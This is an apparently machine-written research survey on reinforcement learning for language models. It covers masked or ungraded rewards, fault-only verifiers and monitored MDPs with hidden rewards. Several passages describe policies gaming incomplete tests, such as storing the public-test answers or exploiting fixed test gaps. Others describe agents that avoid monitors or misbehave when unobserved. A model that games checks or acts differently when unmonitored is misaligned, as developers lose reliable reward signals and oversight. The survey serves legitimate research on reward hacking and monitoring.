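Masking a problem doesn't always make it more common, either. When *SLAI T-Rex-V2* switched to a format with extended reasoning, 27.7% of validation answers ran out of space before the reasoning ended. After 160 training steps the figure was 7.3%, even though training excluded truncated answers. Part of the drop probably came from the model adapting to the new format, so it is only weak evidence about masking. But if successful answers tend to be shorter than unsuccessful ones, training can shorten answers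 without penalising the ones that get cut off.

Kalomaze's objection is also much weaker for server faults. Kalomaze argues against leaving out outcomes that could happen when people use the model. An overloaded disk in a training cluster is not one of them, and the policy can learn nothing useful from it.

### When masking removes too much

Masking can also fail by discarding too much data. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run that stalled after the developer turned on a commonly recommended setting that masks truncated answers. Many answers were long for good reasons and regularly reached the length limit, so the setting discarded most of each batch. Too few answers remained in each group for their scores to differ, and learning stopped without an error message.

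*Explore More, Drift Less* gives a formula that shows how quickly this can happen. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n contains both a success and a failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt at a hard task has a 5% chance of success, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is 81% for 32 attempts and 34% for eight. If masking removes three-quarters of the attempts at random, a group of 32 falls to eight, and a group of eight falls to two, which lowers its chance to 9.5%. So masking does the most damage when groups are small and tasks are hard. If hard tasks also need longer answers, they lose more attempts than easy ones.

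Verma raised the length limit so that good answers could finish, which deals with the cause but takes more computation. He and colleagues found that starting with a limit of 8,000 tokens and later raising it to 16,000 gave about the same final accuracy as using 16,000 throughout, and saved around 100 hours over 1,000 training steps. A short limit can therefore be worthwhile even if it cuts off many answers, as long as training treats those answers sensibly.

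A developer could also replace the missing attempts by sampling more after masking, much as *DAPO* keeps sampling until its batch contains only prompts with both right and wrong answers. However, replacements for long answers will often be long too. If only the attempts that finish count, the replacements also don't correct the bias towards tasks with short answers.

### Penalties instead of exclusion

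Small penalties are another answer to kalomaze's objection, since they discourage a problem without treating it like a wrong answer. *DAPO* uses a length penalty that is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then grows steadily to −1 at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer normally earns +1, so one with 18,432 tokens earns 0.5.

This penalty applies to long answers that still finish, so it can discourage excessive length even if training masks the answers that don't. Kalomaze accepts that the combination could work, because the policy might eventually stop reaching the limit. But if the penalty is too weak, the mask will keep excluding the answers that most need shortening. Kalomaze would be satisfied with the penalty alone, with truncated answers kept as failures, or with a starting model that already writes more concisely.

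For software repair, *Explore More, Drift Less* gives a fixed penalty of −0.2 for a crash or timeout and a reward of 0 for a failed patch. The penalty's effect on training depends on the other attempts in the group. If two of eight attempts pass, four fail their tests and two time out, the advantages are +1.71 for a pass, −0.43 for a failed patch and −0.85 for a timeout.

If nothing passes, the penalty has a much larger effect. With six failed patches and two timeouts, each failed patch gets an advantage of +0.58 and each timeout gets −1.73. A penalty of only −0.02 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. The policy learns that submitting a bad patch is much better than running out of time. That may be useful early in training, when an agent needs to learn to submit something, but not if the timeouts came from careful attempts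 at a hard problem.

*SLAI T-Rex-V2* subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the same group, its method would give a failed patch +0.05 and a timeout −0.15, so a small penalty would still have a small effect. Anyone who wants a mild penalty should therefore check how the training algorithm scales it.

### Who caused the missing verdict?

The results suggest that whether to exclude an ungraded attempt depends on what caused the missing verdict. If the server caused it, the attempt should be left out before the system calculates the group's average. A zero or a small penalty is usually better when the policy caused it, because excluding those attempts means that training no longer discourages the policy from producing them.

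Sometimes both the policy and the grader contribute to an attempt being ungradable. In *SLAI T-Rex-V2*, a program may exceed the size limit of the solver used for grading because the policy modeled the problem inefficiently, or because the problem really is that large. Trying a second solver is better than assigning blame, because it can show whether the program works.

Without a further check, the system has to guess the cause, and it will sometimes guess wrong. *Explore More, Drift Less* acknowledges that its server uses a rule of thumb, and that its authors know of no exact method for an agent that can run any code. The server will therefore count some crashes as its own failures when the agent caused them.

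We can estimate how much this matters. Let m be the average reward of the graded attempts, and leave out the division by the standard deviation. A wrong answer gets an advantage of −m. Suppose the server wrongly blames itself for a share a of the crashes that the agent causes, and scores the rest as 0. Such a crash then gets an average advantage of

−(1 − a) × m

With m = 0.25 and a = 0.2, this is −0.20, compared with −0.25 for a wrong answer. Training still discourages crashes, but slightly less than it discourages wrong answers. If crashes are too rare to affect the average much, a penalty of a × m / (1 − a), or about 0.06, on the crashes that the server recognises as the agent's fault would make training discourage both equally. A penalty of 0.2 would be enough even if the server failed to recognise 44% of the crashes that were the agent's fault.

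The opposite mistake is to blame the agent for a server fault. A good attempt then gets −0.25, or −0.45 with the larger penalty, instead of being left out of training. If server faults are equally likely in all attempts, this mainly slows learning. Blaming the server for the agent's mistake can give the policy a new way to avoid bad scores, so it makes sense to blame the agent when the cause is unclear. That changes if server faults mostly affect a particular kind of good work, such as programs that need a lot of memory, because the policy would then learn to avoid that work.

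Developers can check their attributions by recording how many attempts they exclude and why. Verma recommends tracking the share of each batch that each exclusion setting removes. If the servers and tasks haven't changed, a fault unrelated to the policy should be about as common late in training as at the start. If the excluded share rises as the policy changes, as it did when He and colleagues removed truncated answers, the policy is probably part of the cause.

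## What can be learned from a check that only finds faults?

Scoring ungraded work as zero treats missing evidence as failure, and the opposite mistake is to treat it as success. A program that passes the available tests usually earns a reward of 1, even though the tests may leave out the inputs that break it. Such a pass means only that nobody found a fault, which is closer to "unknown" than to approval.

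In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) use the term "one-sided verifiability" for cases where nearly every output that a check rejects is wrong, but so are a substantial share of those it accepts. They studied three such checks. The first runs the few public tests that come with a programming problem. The second tests whether the answer to a logic puzzle has the right format and uses allowed values, without checking it against the clues. In the third, a language model looks for concrete errors in a mathematical solution and passes it when in doubt.

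The researchers compared these verdicts with full test suites or known answers, using outputs from Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Check | Rejected outputs that are wrong | Accepted outputs that are wrong | Share of wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
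| TACO | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | Format and allowed values | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Language model | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

For the programming problems, the 100% follows from the definition of correctness. A correct program must pass the full test suite, which includes the public tests, so any program that fails a public test is incorrect. Other tests may be less reliable. Gupta and Joshi report that the repair tests language models wrote for one set of software tasks were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting even the reference solution.

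The public tests caught about nine in ten wrong programs on both CodeContests and TACO, but a pass was much weaker evidence that a TACO program was right, because fewer TACO programs were right to begin with. The figures imply that about a quarter of the CodeContests programs were right, compared with 6% on TACO. Of 1,000 TACO programs, about 62 would be right and 938 wrong. The tests would miss about 113 of the wrong ones, so about 113 of the 175 accepted programs would be wrong.

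How much to trust a pass depends on both the check and the policy that produced the output, and both can change. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that worked without reference answers and caught 68% of wrong outputs from weak models but only 17% from strong ones.

Other checks can confirm that an answer is right but can't reliably show that it is wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, when rule-based checkers accept a mathematical answer, it is right at least 99% of the time, but they reject 7–14% of right answers. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a check of this kind. The most common answer among the policy's attempts earns a positive reward only if the proof checker Lean verifies it. If verification is inconclusive, that answer gets no credit, and the others get a fallback reward that averages zero.

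### Training on rejections alone

Xu and colleagues designed their method, negative-only policy optimization, for checks whose rejections are reliable:

1. The policy makes 16 attempts at a problem, and the check accepts or rejects each one.
2. Accepted attempts count as unlabelled, so training does not directly reward them.
3. Each rejected attempt gets a penalty that depends on how likely it is now compared with a reference model, a frozen copy of the original policy.
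4. The system multiplies the penalties by the share of attempts in the group that the check accepted.

The penalty for a rejected attempt y is

(2/β) × log(1 + e^(βΔ)), with Δ = log π(y) − log π_ref(y)

where π and π_ref are the probabilities under the current policy and the reference model, and β controls how quickly the pressure fades. The pressure to make y less likely is 2σ(βΔ), which equals 1 when the two models agree. With β = 0.1, as in the experiments, it halves once the attempt has become about 59,000 times less likely. That sounds extreme, but over 1,000 tokens it means making each token only about 1% less likely.

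When every attempt in a group fails, suppressing those attempts makes other outputs more likely, because probabilities add up to 1. Suppose these failures have a combined probability of 40%, other failures have 59% and right answers have 1%. If training halves the 40% and the rest gain in proportion, other failures rise to about 79% and right answers to only 1.3%. Training then has to suppress those other failures too, and nothing in the group shows which outputs would be better.

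If the check accepts 4 of 16 attempts, each of the 12 penalties gets a weight of 0.25, for a total of 3. If it accepts 12, each of the 4 penalties gets 0.75, and the total is again 3. If it accepts none, the total is 0. Without the weights, the totals would be 12, 4 and 16, so the problems on which the check accepted no attempts would have the most influence.

### Does it work?

Xu and colleagues mainly report pass@16, the percentage of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the average over the five benchmarks was 48.9 with GRPO and 52.9 with the negative-only method. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 48.3 and 52.1. A method that penalises rejected attempts at full strength and rewards accepted ones at a tenth of that strength came second on both models, with 50.7 and 48.8.

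Most of the gain over GRPO came from weighting the groups. Without the weights, the larger model's average fell from 52.1 to 49.4. In a test on unfamiliar programming problems, the smaller model scored 38.5 without weights and 41.4 with them. Weighting by the square or the square root of the accepted share gave 39.6.

The method did worst on OlympiadBench, where it beat GRPO by 0.9 points on the smaller model and lost by 0.5 on the larger one. The language model used as a check caught only 9–13% of wrong solutions there, which left few rejections to learn from. Rejections can also become rare during training. Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted near misses in arithmetic, and by about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer.

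GRPO was also better when the policy had only one attempt. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Benchmark and attempts | Before training | GRPO | Negative-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, 1 | 25.0 | 37.2 | 26.9 |
| CodeContests, 16 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 50.5 |
| CodeContests, 512 | 51.1 | 48.5 | 67.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, 1 | 26.0 | 29.4 | 25.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, 16 | 34.4 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
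| LiveCodeBench, 512 | 42.3 | 41.7 | 50.9 |

The negative-only method greatly increased the number of problems the model could solve when given many attempts, but barely changed its success rate on a single attempt. That is a serious limitation when the only available check finds faults. Xu and colleagues used the full tests to find out whether any attempt was right, but a developer who has only the public tests may be left with several accepted programs and no way to tell which works.

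The method also encourages wrong answers that pass the check. Suppose a policy gives a right answer with probability 0.2, a wrong answer that passes with probability 0.3, and a rejected answer with probability 0.5, and that training adjusts a separate score for each answer, the logarithm of its probability before normalisation. Whether training rewards the accepted answers or penalises the rejected one, the three scores change on average by +0.10, +0.15 and −0.25 times the learning rate. At the start of training, the group weight only rescales this update for each problem.

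The benefit must therefore come from other differences, such as which problems get the most weight, how the penalty fades, and the effects of small samples. GRPO raises the probability of the accepted programs in the group, while suppression spreads the added probability over everything else, including right answers the policy has not yet tried. This would fit the large gains over many attempts and the small gains on a single attempt.

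The main experiments trained and tested on the same problems, although training used only the weak checks. The advantage carried over to other programming problems. After training on CodeContests, pass@16 on three other collections averaged 29.5 with the negative-only method, compared with 23.3 with GRPO and 23.7 before training. But long training on penalties could make the policy's outputs increasingly random, so the researchers evaluated the last version saved before they saw this happen.

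Trusting a pass is not always harmful, either. In one case that Gupta and Joshi survey, incomplete tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but did not affect accuracy on held-out problems.

### Labels of only one kind

Statisticians have studied a similar problem, called positive-unlabelled learning, since the early 2000s. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but usually not the ones a patient doesn't have. A patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may be healthy or may never have taken a test. With a check that only finds faults, the known examples are failures instead of positives, but the mathematics is the same.

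The share of outputs that a check rejects does not show how many are wrong, because the check can miss faults. A developer could estimate the share of faults it catches by planting known ones. If the check rejects 60% of outputs and catches 80% of the planted faults, about 0.6/0.8 = 75% of all outputs are wrong, as are about 37.5% of the outputs it accepts. This assumes that natural faults are as easy to catch as planted ones.

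If the check is equally likely to catch every fault, a model trained to predict rejections can rank outputs correctly. If the check catches 80% of faults, an output with a predicted 20% chance of rejection has a 25% chance of being wrong, and one with a predicted 40% chance of rejection has a 50% chance of being wrong. But if the tests never include large inputs, a program that fails only on large inputs will rank among the best.

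*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) applied these ideas to robots that learn from demonstrations. An earlier method trained a classifier to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the robot's and used its output as the reward, which in effect treated everything the robot did as failure. That assumption becomes less accurate as the robot improves, and the classifier may then rely on irrelevant differences, such as lighting. Xu and Denil instead treated the robot's attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures.

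If η is the share of successes, the average of any quantity over the failures is

(average over all attempts − η × average over successes) / (1 − η)

Suppose half of the attempts succeed (η = 0.5), and the gripper ends up near the object in 60% of all attempts and 90% of demonstrations. It then ends up near the object in (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.9)/0.5 = 30% of failures, an estimate that requires no labelled failures. If η were 0.3, the estimate would be 47%. Xu and Denil set η by hand and kept it fixed, though they acknowledge that it should rise as the policy improves. On a lifting task, setting η too low made the classifier treat everything as failure, and setting it too high made it treat everything as success.

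Researchers trained a classifier to recognise where a reward model was reliable, and set the reward to zero everywhere else. This stopped a robot arm from earning a high reward after dropping an object while its gripper was out of the camera's view. But it also gave unfamiliar situations the same reward as failure.

Xu and Denil suggested using the formula in reverse when the known examples are failures. Xu and colleagues do not attempt this. They avoid guessing η, but their method cannot distinguish good accepted outputs from bad ones.

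### What training records cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no method is guaranteed to find the accepted errors from the training record alone, even if the record includes every prompt, output, verdict, probability and gradient.

Suppose the verifier always accepts programs A and B, and exactly one of them is correct. If we swap which one is correct, the verifier still gives both a reward of 1. With the same random choices, the policy produces the same outputs and receives the same updates, so the record is identical. Any monitor that uses only the record must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and that answer will be wrong in one of them.

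The same reasoning applies to a monitor that only has to detect whether any accepted outputs are wrong. It is as likely to raise an alarm when there are no errors as when there are some. No training rule can guarantee fewer accepted errors without making right answers less likely, because an update that suppresses the error in one case suppresses the right answer in the other. Penalising drift from the original model doesn't help, since the penalty is the same in both cases.

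The proof assumes that the verifier stays fixed, accepts every right output and is the only source of information about correctness. The problem would remain even if the verifier rejected some right outputs. The proof also sets a demanding standard by requiring a guarantee that holds for every possible assignment of right and wrong to the accepted outputs. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor may succeed on particular tasks. For example, a person who sees that a program merely stores the answers to the public tests can conclude that it is wrong, but only by knowing what the program was supposed to do.

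The negative-only results are therefore compatible with the proof. On CodeContests, the negative-only method reduced the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 20.7% to 16.6%, while GRPO increased it. These results may not hold for other problems or models.

The proof is also compatible with what Rad and colleagues more optimistically predict, that training succeeds whenever the verifier does better than chance. They assume random errors, so a wrong program sometimes fails and earns less reward on average than a right one. If the tests have a fixed gap, a program that exploits it passes every time and earns as much as a right one. Moya and colleagues show that, in a simple case with one answer of each kind, training makes an accepted error even more common relative to the right answer whenever the error is already the more common of the two.

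### Evidence from outside the verifier

A developer needs information about correctness that the verifier does not supply, such as hidden tests or an expert's audit of a sample of accepted outputs. Detecting a common problem takes few audits. If 20.7% of accepted outputs are wrong, ten random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, the same chance requires about 230 audits.

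Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct training. Their correction makes audited errors less likely, but they first remove any part of it that would change how fast the acceptance rate grows. If the verifier accepts every right answer, all accepted outputs are either right answers or errors the verifier missed, so any probability the correction takes from those errors must go to right answers.

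The test used a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two right and earlier ones wrong. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

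Audits were unusually informative in this task because copying the hint was an obvious way to produce a wrong answer that passed the check, and labeling one such answer helps with the others. But real programs can pass incomplete tests in many unrelated ways. Audits can also be wrong, and the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover any kind of output that nobody audits.

Choosing audits carefully may make a limited budget go further. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies which outputs are worth paying to label when the model has to generate its own labels for the rest. Moya and colleagues' correction can account for uneven selection by giving more weight to errors that were less likely to be audited, but only if every accepted output has a known, non-zero chance of being audited. Very small chances lead to very large weights, which can make an individual update unreliable.

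## How should an agent learn when some rewards are never observed?

Audits can correct training only for the kinds of output that an auditor might check. Some actions never receive feedback, no matter how often an agent tries them. For example, a household robot may get no ratings for the work it does while its owners are out.

Researchers usually model an agent with a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the agent always sees the reward. In its version, the environment still produces a reward at every step, but a monitor shows the agent either that reward or ⊥, which means the reward is hidden.

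The monitor can have its own states, actions and penalties. An agent might have to press a button to switch it on, or lose 0.2 in reward for each step on which it asks to see the reward. The agent aims to maximise the total of all rewards, seen and unseen, minus any monitoring penalties. If a human supervisor leaves the room, the agent loses its feedback, but its good work still counts toward that total.

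The theory assumes that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it may hide a reward but never replace it with a different number. A test server that records its own crashes as failed tests violates this assumption. The results below therefore apply only to systems that already label unknown verdicts as unknown.

Unobserved rewards are different from sparse rewards. In a maze with a single prize, an agent may see thousands of zeros before it finds the prize, but each zero shows that there was no prize at that spot. If the agent sees ⊥ instead, it doesn't learn whether the prize was there.

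### A snake or a treasure

If the agent can observe every reward under some circumstances, it can eventually learn the best policy. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the agent can't observe every reward. Going right leads to a snake, going up leads to some gold bars, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never see the result of going left.

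Another task in the same paper gives −10 for a snake, 0.1 for gold and 1 for treasure. Going left is worth either −10 or 1, and the agent can never learn which from experience. The researchers' standard for such cases is the minimax-optimal policy, which is the best policy if every reward that can never be observed is as low as possible. This applies the rule of maximising the lower expectation. Going left then counts as −10, so the agent goes up and takes 0.1, even if the treasure is on the left.

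An agent with a single probability p of treasure would go left if p − 10(1 − p) exceeded 0.1, which requires p to be above about 92%. The minimax-optimal agent has no such threshold and would refuse to go left even if similar places had nearly always contained treasure, because the theory includes no way to use that resemblance.

The final policy treats ⊥ as the worst possible score, but the agent still needs to distinguish ⊥ from an observed worst score while it learns. An observed −10 is a reason to stay away, whereas ⊥ may only mean that the monitor was off, in which case the agent should switch it on and try again.

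### Replacing ⊥ with zero

The simplest way to train an ordinary agent in this setting is to replace every ⊥ with zero. Whether that makes the agent cautious or reckless depends on the other rewards. If going up earns 0.1, a zero for going left makes the agent go up. If going up earns −0.1, the same zero makes going left look best, even though a snake may be there.

The effect of replacing ⊥ with zero even depends on the choice of reward scale. If good work earns 1 and bad work earns 0, the replacement steers the agent towards work that the monitor can see, as with GRPO. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that good work earns 0 and bad work earns −1, doesn't change which policy is best in a task with a fixed number of steps. But replacing ⊥ with zero now gives unseen work the same reward as good work, so an agent that sometimes makes mistakes learns to avoid the monitor.

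*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) tests the case in which useful work earns a positive reward. A simulated robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one, and can give up 0.2 per step to see its reward. Watering a dry plant is actually worth 1 without monitoring and 0.8 with it. If an unobserved reward (⊥) counts as zero, watering without monitoring seems to be worth 0, so the robot has a reason to monitor. In the experiment, it went further and monitored on every step.

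A second robot learned only from steps with a visible reward, and it paid for monitoring whenever it watered a plant. A third robot used the visible rewards to train a reward model, which then predicted the hidden ones. This robot soon stopped paying for monitoring and still watered the plants properly.

The same arithmetic would apply to penalties. Watering a wet plant carries a penalty of 1.2 with monitoring on, but appears to carry none with it off. A robot trained with zeros in place of unobserved rewards would have no reason to avoid overwatering when monitoring was off.

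### Exploring without feedback

Agents often explore optimistically. They assume that anything untried is very good, try it, and lower their estimate if the reward is lower than expected. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this fails when rewards can be hidden. An agent in a corridor starts near a small coin, with a large coin at the far end. It can see what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. The optimistic agent overrates both coins and takes the nearer one without pressing the button. It sees ⊥ instead of the coin's value, so its estimate stays high and it keeps taking the same coin forever.

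Their solution is to make exploration independent of reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and picks the least-tried combination as its goal. If log t / N is above a threshold, where t is the number of steps so far and N is the goal's count, the agent travels to the goal. Otherwise it does what currently seems best. With a threshold of 1, the agent aims to try each combination at least 7 times in the first 1,000 steps, but only 14 times in the first million, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time. The agent learns routes to its goals from whether it has arrived, which it can always observe.

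Of six methods tested in small simulated worlds with five kinds of monitor, only this one found the best policy in the vast majority of runs. The optimistic agent was the most efficient method in the predictable worlds when it could see every reward, but randomly hiding nonzero rewards half the time was enough to mislead it.

The method is guaranteed to work only if the agent can observe every reward in some way. Kazemipour and colleagues extended the theory to rewards that are never visible, using two kinds of episode. In one kind, the agent acts on its current estimates and assumes the lowest possible reward for anything whose reward it has never observed. That assumption alone would stop it from investigating, so in the other kind it ignores the task and tries to observe rewards it hasn't seen yet.

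To decide where to look, the agent estimates how likely another attempt is to reveal a reward. After n attempts that all showed ⊥, it uses the optimistic estimate

1 − e^(−β/n)

where β sets how persistent the agent is. With β = 3, the estimate is 0.95 after one attempt, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. If the true chance were that high, a run of n blanks would still happen about 5% of the time. Kazemipour and colleagues thus let the agent give up gradually, as the evidence grows that a reward is hidden for good.

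They prove that the agent performs close to the minimax-optimal policy on all but a limited number of steps. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of observing a reward. If a monitor works 5% of the time instead of always, the limit is 20 times as high. They also show that no algorithm could do much better in how its limit depends on ρ.

The new method beat the 2024 method on 43 of 48 test problems and matched it on the other five. In another task, some cells had a hidden reward of −10. The new agent learned to avoid them, while the older one kept visiting them because nothing corrected its random initial guesses. This comparison is a little unfair because, as Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge, the older method would also have learned to avoid the cells if it had started with pessimistic guesses.

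Both algorithms count visits, so they need an environment small enough for the agent to return to the same state many times, but a language model rarely writes the same long answer twice.

### Guessing rewards that nobody has seen

Larger problems require generalising from one state to another. The plant-watering task has more than 10¹⁸ states, so Mohammedalamen and Bowling used a neural network as the reward model. In one version, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of a room. This problem is unsolvable under the theory, because no observation could show whether plants on the right need water too. But the network generalised as if all plants were alike, and the robot did almost equally well in both halves.

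They then put cacti, which water harms, in the right half only. Although the cacti looked different to the robot, it watered them about as often as the other plants. A minimax-optimal robot would have left the cacti unwatered but let the ordinary plants dry out. The observed rewards were compatible with either policy, so a developer who prefers one is relying on knowledge about plants that the robot doesn't have.

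A compromise is to rely on the reward model only where the evidence supports it. The researchers trained 500 reward models with different random starting points. The cautious robot drew ten at a time and learned from whichever predicted the worst result. The researchers tested it in a garden with ordinary plants and cacti throughout, and unfamiliar plants only in the right half.

The original robot watered one of these new types about four times per episode, roughly as often as ordinary plants. The cautious robot watered it a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants 16–29% more often. So the method made the robot cautious about new plants without making it cautious about ordinary ones. However, this robot had already learned from the cacti on the left that watering some plants is harmful. If it had only seen plants that need water, all 500 models might have predicted that every plant does.

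### Learning with sets of possible outcomes

Another group of theories uses credal sets to build worst-case reasoning into the learner. They start from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees the outcome of each choice. In the standard version, each arm has a fixed probability distribution over outcomes. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives each arm a fixed credal set instead. In every round an adversary may pick any distribution from the set, and the learner doesn't know the sets in advance.

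In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights. Residents make a stable average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema changes unpredictably. The city can estimate that average and choose timings that work tolerably well for any split.

The measure of success is regret, the gap between what the learner could have guaranteed if it had known the sets and what it actually earned:

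regret after T rounds = T × V* − expected total reward

where V* is the highest lower expected reward of any arm. If one arm averages between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other between 0.4 and 0.8, V* is 0.4. A learner that earns 380 over 1,000 rounds has a regret of 20. If conditions are kind and it earns 600, its regret is −200, even if the other arm would have earned 700. This is a modest standard, since it never requires the learner to take advantage of good luck.

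Kosoy gives an algorithm for a large class of problems with linear structure. Its total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

These credal sets describe uncertainty about outcomes, and the learner is given the reward function. It observes how many people drove where and can calculate their waiting time, which the reward function penalizes. A grader that returns "unknown" has the whole answer but can't determine how good it is, and the theory does not by itself solve ignorance about what is good.

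The early work on this framework also did not address how much computation the learner needs. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), which uses a newer name for the same framework, gives an efficient algorithm for a special case. In that case, the set of arms and the set of outcomes are each a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome.

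The learner keeps a region of arm and outcome combinations that it considers plausible. It chooses the arm with the best worst case, where outcomes outside the region count for less the further away they are. It plays that arm until the average outcome lies clearly outside the region, then expands the region to include it. Expansions are rare, and regret again grows roughly as √T. The researchers' version had a regret bound of T^(2/3), which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved to √T using their notes. Over a million rounds, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring other factors.

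Small changes make the problem NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list, is one such change. Learning can also be hard even when the agent knows how to find the best arm for any given hypothesis. The efficient case therefore seems narrow.

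### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, extends this approach to agents whose hypotheses may not include a full description of the world. It uses ordinary probabilities where there is a basis for them and assumes the worst case where there is none. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working implementation, for simple problems whose state doesn't change.

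Each hypothesis in their agent has a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and values a plan with return f at

λ × E_μ[f] + b

The agent judges the plan by the lowest of these values. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent moves what they contributed to the plan's expected return into b instead of discarding it. If they contributed 0.3 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under another, those amounts still count when the agent finds the worst case. This keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan, which simpler update rules for credal sets often fail to do.

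The first test with real uncertainty used the two arms described above, whose average rewards could change at every step within the ranges 0.3–0.7 and 0.4–0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme case, so some chose the first arm. But Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, so this test shows only that a bad prior can be harmful.

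In the second test, the agents had to learn which of two arms paid 1 with probability 0.7 and which paid 1 with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the arm that paid more often also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The reported losses imply that this chance was 1% per pull and that each run lasted 100 rounds. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm with the higher expected reward.

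| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. It did poorly when nearly all worlds were safe. Its median regret there was 39.6, which means that it chose the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds.

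A Bayesian using a single probability could also have avoided the catastrophes. In a risky world, the arm with the higher ordinary reward averages 0.7 − 10 = −9.3. A Bayesian who knows which arm that is, and thinks the world is risky with probability q, expects 0.7 − 10q from it and 0.3 from the other, so it will avoid the dangerous arm whenever q is above 4%. The experiment is still good evidence against trusting a confident prior when mistakes are very harmful.

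### Recovering missing rewards from what happened next

Other data can sometimes provide information about an unobserved reward. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) use records from an old policy to estimate how well a new one would perform when rewards are missing not at random, meaning that the chance of a reward being missing depends on its value. For example, patients who feel worse may skip the questionnaire that asks how they feel, but the hospital still records their laboratory results.

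The main identifying assumption is that, given the current state, the action and the true reward, the next state doesn't depend on whether anyone recorded that reward. The next state must also carry enough information to distinguish the possible rewards, and every reward must have some chance of being recorded.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients improve, earning a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. Only 20% of those who improved return the questionnaire, compared with 60% of the others. The records then contain 100 ones and 300 zeros, which suggests an improvement rate of 25%.

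Everyone has a laboratory test the next day. Among patients with a questionnaire, 80% of those who improved and 30% of those who didn't have a good test result. By the identifying assumption, these percentages also apply to everyone else. We now look for two numbers, one for a good test result and one for a bad one, that average to the true reward in both groups:

0.8 × good + 0.2 × bad = 1

0.3 × good + 0.7 × bad = 0

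The solution is 1.4 for a good result and −0.6 for a bad one. Of the 1,000 patients, 550 have a good result, so the average is 0.55 × 1.4 − 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.5, which is the true improvement rate. Wei and colleagues call this kind of rule a bridge function. They use it to fill in only the missing rewards, and they don't need to model why patients skip the questionnaire.

In simulations with 20%, 40% and 80% of rewards missing, the method had smaller errors than four alternatives. The researchers also used hospital records of 13,943 patients with sepsis and hid some of the rewards. The method's estimates stayed close to those from the complete data, while the other methods' errors grew as more rewards went missing. The sepsis test was probably easy, however, because the reward was the improvement in an organ failure score, and the recorded states included that score, so the next state largely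 revealed the hidden reward.

The assumption would fail if doctors read the questionnaires and changed a patient's treatment in response, since the next day's test would then depend on whether the patient had returned a questionnaire. The method also can't help with the snake and the treasure, because the bridge function can't be learned from records in which the reward never appears.

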